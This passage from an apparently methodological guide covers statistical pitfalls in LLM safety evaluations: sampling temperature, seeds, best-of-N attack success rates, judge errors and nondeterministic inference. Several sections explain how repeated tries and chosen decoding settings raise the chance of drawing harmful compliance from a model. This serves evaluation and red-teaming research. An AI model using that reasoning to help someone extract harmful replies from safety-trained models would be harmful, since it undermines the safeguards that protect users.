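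Filling an empty cell with results from the model's default settings would mislead readers, who would take them for results at the listed temperature. It is better to mark the cell as unavailable and report the default results separately. Comparisons between models should use only cells with results for every model, as Li and colleagues did.

A harder problem arises when a server accepts the setting but the output hardly changes. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 2,880 generations. The experiment simulated psychiatric patients and did not measure refusals, but it used the same kind of hosted models as many safety studies. Four models filled in a depression questionnaire for 12 demographic profiles. Each model completed it 30 times per profile at the provider's default settings and 30 times at temperature 0. The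 outcome was how often two answers to the same prompt fell into different severity categories.

| Model | Default settings | Temperature 0 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3% | 1.6% | −35.8 (−41.8 to −29.1) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.5% | 4.1% | −19.3 (−29.9 to −10.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.6% | 9.1% | −15.6 (−23.9 to −8.1) |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.4% | 37.8% | −3.7 (−9.8 to +2.0) |

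Temperature 0 made GPT-4o-mini almost perfectly consistent and had no clear effect on GLM-4.7. Keough concludes that "a decoding instruction is a request and not a guarantee", but the experiment can't show whether GLM-4.7's server applied the setting. In Keough's main study, GLM-4.7 was the only one of the four models that wrote out its reasoning before answering, at an average of 1,400 tokens, so small computational differences could have changed its answers even if the server did apply it. Either way, a grid column labelled "temperature 0" doesn't contain repeatable output from this model.

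Researchers can detect the problem in a short pilot by sending the same few prompts many times at each temperature and comparing how much the answers vary. If they reach the model through a service that spreads requests over several providers, they should also use only one provider. Keough did this for GLM-4.7 so that both temperatures would run at the same quantization level.

Consistent output can also hide useful information. In 15 of Keough's 48 combinations of model and profile, the answers at default settings were divided over whether the patient's score reached the treatment threshold, with at least a fifth on each side. Keough found that the output at temperature 0 gave only one side, with no sign that the case was borderline. Greedy decoding can hide a borderline refusal in the same way, as in the three-token example.

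### Average, deployment setting or worst case

Once the grid is complete, someone will want a single number from it. Suppose the team runs its five settings and gets these compliance rates.

| Setting | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10.0% | 13.0% | 3.0 points |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | 12.0% | 18.0% | 6.0 points |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 1.0 | 12.5% | 19.0% | 6.5 points |
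| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 | 13.0% | 21.0% | 8.0 points |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | 14.0% | 20.0% | 6.0 points |

The average difference over the five rows is 5.9 points. If the team gives each of the three temperatures equal weight, the average is 5.4, because greedy decoding then counts for a third of the total instead of a fifth. Both weightings are acceptable, but neither corresponds to anything a user would experience. An average over a grid depends as much on the choice of settings as on the model, and adding another high temperature would change it. It is most useful for summarizing whether an effect persists across settings, and only when reported with the individual cells.

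A company deciding whether to release B in its chat product needs the row for that product's settings, which gives 6 points. Keough likewise reported the main results at each provider's defaults, because those are what a developer gets without changing anything. But settings change. If the company later switches to greedy decoding, the table suggests an effect of 3 points, which a study with only one row would not have shown.

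The worst case matters more for open weights, because anyone who downloads B can choose the setting at which it complies most often. That setting is temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.9, where B complies with 21% of the requests. Someone who can try several settings on each request will get B to comply with more of them, because a request that fails at one setting may succeed at another. The team should state whether its worst case is the compliance rate at the worst single setting or the share of requests that succeed at at least one setting.

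Luck also inflates the highest value in a grid, as it does the highest-scoring questions in a pilot. Suppose the true difference between A and B were 6 points at all five settings. With independent errors and the earlier comparison's standard error of about 1.9 points, the largest of the five estimates would average about 8 points. The real inflation would be smaller because all the settings use the same requests, but the 8 points in the table could easily be a chance result. The team can check by running that setting again with fresh sampling seeds and reporting the second result.

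For A and B, the most defensible choice is to register the result at the product's setting as the primary one, publish all five rows, and rerun the worst one if the weights will be public. A team that sees the grid before deciding which kind of number to report could choose anything from 3 to 8 points and have a respectable reason for it.

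## Repeated sampling from one model

Each cell in the team's grid holds one reply per request, generated with a single sampling seed, so the grid does not show how much the rates would change under another seed.

### What a sampling seed does

A seed starts a fixed procedure for generating "random" numbers, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. To choose a token, a simple sampler takes the next number in the sequence, which is between 0 and 1, and finds where it falls among the token probabilities. In the three-token example at temperature 1.0, a number below 0.665 gives "I", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "Sure", and a higher one gives "Here". If seed 42 started with 0.37 and seed 43 with 0.81, B would refuse with seed 42 and comply with seed 43.

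Seed numbers are arbitrary, so results from seed 43 are no closer to those from seed 42 than to those from seed 9,000. Fixing the seed at 42 makes a run repeatable, but the run is still a single draw and may be unusual.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that bargain for their users, ran the model Qwen3.5-9B with three seeds. The main success rate was 30%, 30% and 29%, while the model obeyed instructions planted in its input in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases. The second rate is calculated from fewer cases, so chance affects it more. Using only the first seed would have given a rate about ten points higher than using either of the others.

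The size of this variation depends on how compliance is distributed across the requests. If B always complies with 72 of the 400 requests and never with the rest, every seed gives 18%. If B complies with each request 18% of the time, the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one run.

### Twenty replies to each request

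Larsen's 20 runs of 876 requests combined four temperatures with five seeds, 42 to 46. The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no jailbreak wording added. These figures are from the October 2026 version of the paper.

Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) is the share of a request's replies that received its most common label:

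SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

One request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliances, so its index, the share of responses with the most common label, is 11/20, or 0.55. An index of 1 means the label never changed, and the minimum is about a third. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that complied with every request would score 1. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average index, 0.965, although it refused least often. Qwen 3 8B refused most often and tied for the lowest index, 0.938.

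The flip rate is the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

| Model | All 20 runs | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

Over the whole grid, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. Between 5% and 12% flipped even at temperature 0, because of small computational differences and an inconsistent judge.

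Flip rates are comparable only between studies with the same number of runs, because each extra run is another chance to see a change. A request that gets a different label in 5% of runs will show a flip in 23% of five-run tests and 64% of twenty-run tests. The "all 20 runs" column is higher partly for this reason.

The flips also vary in seriousness. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate over the whole grid fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the requests that flipped had moved only between refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, the rate was 17.8%.

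Copyright requests account for much of the instability. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword after the runs and found 112 about copyrighted material, with an average index of 0.568. About 89% of them were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark without copyright requests would probably give considerably steadier results. All four models are fairly small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen did not test whether larger ones flip as often.

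### How many samples are enough

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often the label from one or three runs matched the majority label from all of them.

| Runs used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

To exceed 97% agreement, Larsen recommends one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, all five seeds at temperatures of 0.7 or above, and ten samples when pooling temperatures.

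These numbers somewhat overstate agreement because each run is compared with a majority that includes it. Suppose a model complies with a request half the time and refuses otherwise. A run from a set of five will match that set's majority about 69% of the time, but a new run would match it only 50% of the time.

The advice is also about the most common label, which may not be what a safety team needs. If B complies with a request in 8 of 20 replies, the majority label is refusal. More runs make that label more certain, but it still doesn't show the 40% compliance rate. If the team wants the average compliance rate over its requests, one reply per request gives an unbiased estimate, and further replies reduce its noise. Finding rare failures takes many more replies.

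### The average rate and the chance of at least one failure

The per-response rate is the chance that a single reply complies. Someone who can keep asking cares about the chance that at least one of k replies complies. If the model complies with a request with probability p each time, independently, then all k replies avoid compliance with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(at least one compliance in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

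With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the probability that at least one reply complies is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A third possible rule counts a request only if all k replies comply, which happens with probability pᵏ.

| Chance per reply | At least one of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 34.9% |

The formula works for one request with its own p. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that applying it to an average over unequal requests generally gives the wrong answer. Suppose 100 requests have an average compliance rate of 10%. If each has p = 0.1, about 65 will produce at least one compliance within ten tries. If ten always get compliance and ninety never do, the number is ten however many times each is tried. Variation in p between requests can only lower the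 true number, so the formula gives an upper limit when applied to an average.

Larsen's results look closer to the uneven case. Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request ever produced full compliance, and in half of those the expected number of tries was two or fewer.

Two models can therefore change rank as k grows. Suppose model A complies with every request 12% of the time, while model B always complies with 72 of the 400 requests and never with the others. B's compliance rate on single replies is 18%, 6 points worse than A's. Over ten tries, A complies at least once with about 72% of the requests, and B still with 18%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed a reversal between two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower success rate on one try had the higher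 rate by the 15th try.

The rate for a large k is also hard to estimate from a smaller sample. One method is to estimate each request's p from, say, 100 replies and put it into the formula. A request with p = 0.002 has an 82% chance of producing no compliance in 100 replies. Its estimated rate is then zero for any k, although the true chance of at least one compliance in 1,000 tries is 86%. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this method's estimates for 1,000 tries differed from the measured rate by an average of 12.0 points.

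Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.7 points by modelling how p varies across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Their formula extends the rate R(n), measured over n tries, to a larger number N:

R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n / N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve. With a rate of 60% at 100 tries and α = 0.4, the formula predicts 84% at 1,000 tries. The predicted rate always approaches 100% as tries increase, so the formula cannot represent requests that a model would never answer. It is therefore safer for modest extrapolation than for claims about unlimited attempts.

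### One name for several success rates

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, but they use the term for any of these quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The study got the 89% by generating 392 replies to each request across 49 decoding settings and choosing the most promising, but used only one reply per request for the 31%. With 392 tries, even a request with p = 0.01 has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two percentages do not show which method works better.

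Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies per request at every setting. The rate for single replies stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one qualifying reply among the 49 rose with temperature. Much of the apparent effect of decoding on these models therefore came from counting a request if any of its replies qualified.

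The any-of-49 rate can rise while the average stays the same because a higher temperature spreads compliance over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature a model complies with one request 40% of the time and with another 0% of the time, and that at a higher temperature these rates become 30% and 10%. The average is 20% at both temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one compliant response in 49 tries rises from 50% to nearly 100%.

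An attack can also look more effective than it is if it gets more tries than the unmodified requests. Chu and colleagues (2024) gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per request but the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries at temperature 2.0, their success rate was 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the remaining five-point gap means little, but most of the original gap may have come from the extra tries.

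Judge errors accumulate over repeated samples in the same way as real failures, so an error rate that has little effect in a single-reply study can account for most of the apparent successes in an any-of-100 result. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times at temperature 0.8. None of the requests had succeeded in their single-reply test. With 100 replies each, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% when measured by a search for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, 50% by a language-model judge and about 42% by one person's informal reading. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, independently each time, would flag 63% of requests at least once in 100 safe replies.

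The study lists seed 0 for the single-reply runs and says that the repeated runs kept the other settings. A fixed seed should have produced nearly identical replies, so the seed presumably changed between calls, but the paper does not give the values.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) prefer the strict all-of-k rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the judge finds harm in every one of k evaluations. Raising k from one to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points, and they conclude that single-evaluation rates are inflated. However, a single evaluation estimates how often an attack succeeds, while requiring harm in all ten measures how reliably it succeeds. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, so in these tests it reflected the judge's randomness and not the attacked models' behaviour. The paper gives the number of prompts as ten in one place and 1,000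 in another, which makes the precision of its figures hard to assess.

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the paper states the number of tries, the rule for combining them and whether the researchers stopped at the first success. Saving the label of every reply is better, because anyone can then calculate the other rates. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough. For A and B, the team could register ten seeds, with the average compliance rate as the primary measure and the any-of-ten rate as a secondary one.

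### Sharing seeds between two models

The specimen registration gives A and B the same sampling seed. If they were identical copies of one model, different seeds would make their replies differ, and one copy might look safer by luck. A shared seed prevents this when computation is exact, because every reply matches and the measured difference is correctly zero.

For models that are similar but not identical, the gain depends on how closely their results move together. If X_A and X_B are 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise, then

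Var(X_A − X_B) = Var(X_A) + Var(X_B) − 2 Cov(X_A, X_B)

With separate seeds, the covariance between the two models' replies to any given request is zero. Suppose the first token determines whether a model complies, and A complies with a request 20% of the time and B 30%. With separate seeds, the variance of the difference between their replies is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. With a shared random number, both refuse below 0.7, only B complies between 0.7 and 0.8, and both comply above 0.8. The models then disagree only 10% of the time and the variance is 0.09, so the team needs about a quarter as many replies for the same precision.

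Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that sharing seeds reduces variance in some simple cases with one-token answers. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, sharing seeds cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. They expect the largest benefit for closely related models, such as fine-tunes of the same base model. They did not test refusals.

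Sharing random numbers has less effect on long replies. Once A and B choose different tokens, they continue from different texts, and the next shared number selects from two unrelated lists of probabilities. If the models agree on each token 99% of the time, their replies are identical after 100 tokens in 37% of cases and after 512 tokens in fewer than 1%. Sharing may still help if the opening words determine whether the model refuses, because the labels can match even when the later text doesn't.

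The two models can also draw different random numbers for the same request. If A's first reply uses 40 random numbers and B's uses 60, the models start the second request at different points in the sequence. The team should therefore give every request its own seed, for example by hashing the registered seed with the request's number, and use that seed for both models.

*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of diverging text by matching whole replies. The method draws a reply from the original model and reuses it for the updated one with probability min(1, p_new / p_old), where p_new and p_old are the updated and original models' probabilities of producing that reply. Otherwise it draws a new reply in a way that keeps the updated model's overall distribution correct. Shared replies cancel out of the difference between the models' scores, so the judge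 need not score them. For two small models, this removed 56% and 90% of the judge calls that remained after reusing scores for repeated replies. The method needs the probability of each complete reply, which limits it mostly to open-weight models.

Sharing seeds leaves each model's expected compliance rate unchanged, so it cannot bias the difference between A and B. It can change the outcome when a judge compares replies side by side and picks a winner. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that, with three or more models, such comparisons can rank the models differently under shared and separate seeds, even with unlimited samples. The team also needs several shared seeds, because each one is a single draw. *Cord* (2026), a paper on text generation with diffusion models, notes that shared and separate seeds are equivalent under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw.

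## Why outputs differ at temperature zero

The softmax formula is undefined at temperature zero, so software picks the top token instead, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so changing the sampling seed from 42 to 43 cannot change the reply. Larsen nonetheless saw labels change between runs at temperature zero, partly because of differences in the replies that began with rounding.

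### From a rounded sum to a different reply

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds up.

Language models usually run in 16-bit number formats, which round coarsely. BF16, a common one, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 10 for FP16 and 23 for the 32-bit format FP32. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in different orders. In BF16, starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back to 1. Adding the small numbers to each other first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.0078, the next number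 BF16 can hold. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

Each logit depends on many sums like these. GPUs, the chips that run large models, compute them with small programs called kernels, which can divide a long sum among many processor cores and then combine the partial totals. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that outputs do not usually vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, although this is a popular explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits, and the kernels that generate text rarely combine partial totals in the order they arrive.

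Outputs usually differ because the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, has changed. With a large batch, each core can work through whole sums for different requests. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several of them, which changes the order of addition. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would return exactly the same replies. A single user cannot arrange this, because the batch depends on how busy the server is.

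Rounding usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the top token leads by a wide margin, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs on the same question that matched until one position. There, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first run therefore chose "know" and the second chose "have", and the two answers diverged from there.

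Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the changes in probability directly. They ran four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, placing each test question in batches of 2 to 16 with other questions. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved, and all four models behaved similarly. The softmax formula helps to explain this. If one logit shifts by a small amount δ and the others stay fixed, the token's probability p changes by about

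p(1 − p)δ

A shift of 0.1 in a token's logit moves a 50% probability by 2.5 percentage points and a 99% probability by only 0.1. Fu and colleagues suggest that models differ in how stable their text is mainly because some are more often confident or write shorter answers. If so, researchers could estimate a model's instability from the token probabilities in a single run. Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures, where a shifted probability can change which token a given random number selects.

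### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The 1,000 replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Other near-ties between possible next tokens produced the later differences.

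Yuan and colleagues tested whether changing the hardware or batch size affects benchmark scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the configurations. The length of its answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, averaged over the problems.

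AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a spread of 9 percentage points is fewer than three answers. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the spread was much smaller even though most of the outputs changed.

| Model | Answers that differed, BF16 | Answers that differed, FP32 | Spread in accuracy, BF16 | Spread in accuracy, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.6% | 5.8% | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
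| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% | 6.0% | 1.59 points | 0.23 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 1.8% | 0.83 points | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 9.2% | 0.94 points | 0.13 points |

An answer counts as different here if any of the 12 configurations produced different text, and the spread is the standard deviation across configurations. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for reporting a single greedy run, but where resources allow, they prefer several sampled runs with a mean and error bars. With 64 sampled answers per AIME'24 problem, mean accuracy varied between configurations by less than 0.9 points in BF16, and FP32 did not consistently reduce this variation. During sampling, a rounding difference has much the same effect as a new seed, so averaging over many answers reduces both kinds of noise.

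Running one request at a time removes the effect of the batch, but outputs can still differ for other reasons. Many servers use prefix caching, which saves the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested prefix caching with greedy decoding and a batch size of one, on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations. With Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, turning caching on changed the output in 37.4% of tasks for 16-bit weights and 82.5% for 4-bit weights. On school mathematics problems, some answers became correct and others became wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. Safety studies often put the same system prompt before every request, which lets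 the server reuse cached results, so the team should turn caching off or clear the cache before each run.

### Identical text and identical safety results

When a safety study is rerun, its refusal rate can stay the same even if most of the replies change, because "I can't help with that" and "I cannot assist with this" get the same label. The rate can also change when only a few replies differ, if all of those switch from refusal to compliance. Researchers therefore have to measure the stability of the wording and the stability of the refusal rate separately.

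Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied the batch size from 1 to 32 for three small models at temperature zero. Automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% on tests of knowledge and reasoning. One person read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the safety figure to about 0.16%. Most of the others were refusals that the scorer misread after their wording changed. In the invented study of 400 requests, a rate of 0.16% amounts to less than one label.

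In an extension to 15 models, between 0% and 2.39% of labels changed, depending on the model, and safety labels no longer changed more often than the others. At 2.39%, about ten of 400 labels would change, which would shift the refusal rate by 2.4 points if all ten moved the same way. The changes in the extension went in both directions, however, with 159 towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. These counts come from automatic scoring and probably include many false changes.

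*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, June 2026) provides the clearest comparison between text and safety results. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the larger target model checks together, keeping those that pass. Kadadekar tested whether a draft model with poor safety training could let harmful text through. In the main experiment, which used three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, adding a draft model changed the text of 267 out of 2,859 replies but the safety label of only ten.

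Kadadekar then changed one part of the setup at a time. Runs with seeds 123 and 456 produced byte-identical outputs in all 12,018 comparisons, as they should under greedy decoding. Agreement between seeds at temperature zero shows only that the software repeated the same calculation, so it is not evidence that a safety result is robust. Replacing the draft model with one trained to prefer harmful replies also left all 4,006 outputs identical, although that model on its own refused only 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft model.

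Switching from FP16 to BF16 changed the text much more. The abstract gives 36% to 53% as the share of bytes that changed, but the detailed results give it as the share of replies that stayed identical, so roughly half to two thirds of the replies changed.

| Target and draft | Identical replies | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in safety score on jailbreaks | Change in TruthfulQA score |
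|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B and 1B | 39.9% | −1.0 points | −0.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 1.5B | 36.2% | 0.0 points | +2.7 points | +2.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B and 0.5B | 52.7% | 0.0 points | +1.8 points | −2.4 points |

Most of the changes were in phrasing, and none of the 600 changed pairs that Kadadekar inspected by hand had switched between refusal and compliance. The safety rates therefore stayed close even though much of the text changed. Kadadekar also reports all nine differences as equivalent within a margin of 3 points, which is hard to accept for the jailbreak change of 2.7 points. To pass the usual test, its 90% interval would have to extend less than 0.3 points above the estimate. Even if all 4,006 replies for that pair had been independent jailbreak tests, the interval would have extended at least 0.4 points above it. Kadadekar estimates that a single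 comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 7 to 8 points or more.

The study covers only greedy decoding in vLLM 0.19, with single-turn tests and target models of at most 3 billion parameters. A run with a 70-billion-parameter target had no matching run without a draft, so it cannot show whether the draft made a difference. At higher temperatures, the seed and the method for accepting draft tokens can both affect the reply, but the study did not test either effect.

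### Making the calculation repeat

Researchers who run their own models can remove most of this variation, most directly by using batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's replies about Feynman were identical. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had seemed to change with batch size in the batch study. With standard vLLM, 22 labels changed again, and with its batch-invariant mode, none did.

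Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another widely used program for running models. The slowdown can be worse for a company with mixed traffic. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed exact repetition cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56%. Newer designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and achieves 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels. A team generating a few thousand replies for a safety study can usually accept any of these slowdowns.

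Support for deterministic inference has widened but is still incomplete. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta. An earlier version of the page listed only two recent series of NVIDIA chips, while the current one adds older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that users have to switch on.

A deterministic mode may also fail to repeat exactly for a particular model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define inference as deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state give bit-identical logits at every position, however the server schedules the work. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two attention kernels, by varying the batch, the division of the prompt into chunks, the use of cached text, and whether the server processed a text token by token or all at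 once. Three of the four setups matched every time on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every test on Gemma 3 4B. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so a team should check the list and run a short test on its own checkpoint. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Higher precision is an alternative where no suitable kernels exist. FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, so they rarely flip the choice between two nearly tied tokens, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explores fine-tuning a model to reduce these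 flips, but this doesn't help when measuring an existing checkpoint because fine-tuning produces a different one.

A team can also keep the type and number of GPUs, the software version, the batch size and the cache state the same. This is easy for a rerun in the same laboratory, but another team needs matching equipment. Batch-invariant kernels do not remove that requirement, because they fix the order of addition for one hardware and software setup, and a different GPU may still give different bits.

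### What hosted models leave out of reach

Users of a hosted model cannot choose its kernels, number format or batch. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes a statement in Anthropic's documentation that "results will not be fully deterministic" at temperature zero. It also finds that hosted services do not currently guarantee exact repetition. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, does not claim exact reproducibility for the same reason. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of AI agents in medicine, three of four locally run models showed no measured instability at temperature zero, while a hosted model showed some.

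Providers can also change a model without notice. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial safeguard from OpenAI, which offers a seed setting and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes to its systems. OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" results. A changed fingerprint shows the team that something is different, but it does not restore the earlier system.

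A team comparing two hosted models can at least alternate requests between them, so that a busy hour or an update is less likely to affect only one. It can also repeat a few requests throughout the study to see how much the replies vary. If all the replies change on the same day, an update is a more likely cause than rounding.

### The dispute over exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab treats differences between replies to identical requests as a fault that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues think this is the wrong goal, because a language model defines a probability distribution over replies and a single fixed reply per prompt hides most of it. The hidden part includes rare harmful replies that appear only when researchers sample repeatedly and vary the wording of a prompt. They would rather keep the meaning of replies stable and make the distribution of results reproducible, so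 that repeated studies find the same rates.

*GYROval* cites Miller, who argues against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one example, going from temperature 1 to temperature 0 raises a variance from 1/12 to 1/4, the values for requests whose chances of compliance are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If a team draws many replies per request at temperature 1, each request contributes its own compliance rate, and the standard error over 400 requests is about 1.4 points. With greedy decoding, each request contributes either 0 or 1, and the standard error rises to 2.5 points. Greedy decoding can also bias the result, as in the three-token example.

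Most of these objections apply to greedy decoding or to relying on one reply, not to exact repetition itself. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a sampling seed at temperatures above zero, so a team can draw ten varied replies to each request with ten seeds and later regenerate each one exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits, but they do not want it to be the default aim.

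Exact repeatability makes changes in results easier to trace. If a model's compliance rate moves by two points after a software update, and the old setup never repeated exactly, the team cannot easily tell a coding error from rounding. If the old setup always gave identical replies, any difference must come from something that changed. Repeatability also helps an auditor investigating a harmful reply, who can rerun the request to check whether the stated model and settings produce it. Neither use requires assuming that a single reply is typical of the model.

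## Retraining the model with a different seed

With deterministic software, the team can regenerate all of checkpoint B's replies, but it still doesn't know how a second fine-tune on the same dialogues would behave. An accurate measurement of B is enough for a company that plans to release B, because it will ship exactly those weights. Supporting a claim about the training method requires several fine-tunes of each recipe, because sending B 40,000 requests instead of 400 would measure that checkpoint more precisely without showing how much checkpoints vary.

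*The MultiBERTs* (2021) makes this distinction for BERT, an early language model from Google, and provides a set of BERT models pretrained with different seeds. It recommends resampling both the seeds and the test items when calculating an interval, so that the interval reflects random variation from both.

If repeated runs of one recipe give rates with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between single runs of two equally safe recipes has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. Chance alone pushes that difference past the following threshold only 5% of the time:

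1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses this threshold as the smallest difference between two single runs that exceeds seed noise. If σ is 2.1 percentage points, the value that one jailbreak study found for post-training seeds, the threshold is 5.8 points. The 6-point difference between A and B would barely exceed it, even before allowing for the noise from using only 400 requests. Results from the recipes for A and B may vary more or less than that across seeds, and we can't tell from one run of each.

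### Pretraining seeds and post-training seeds

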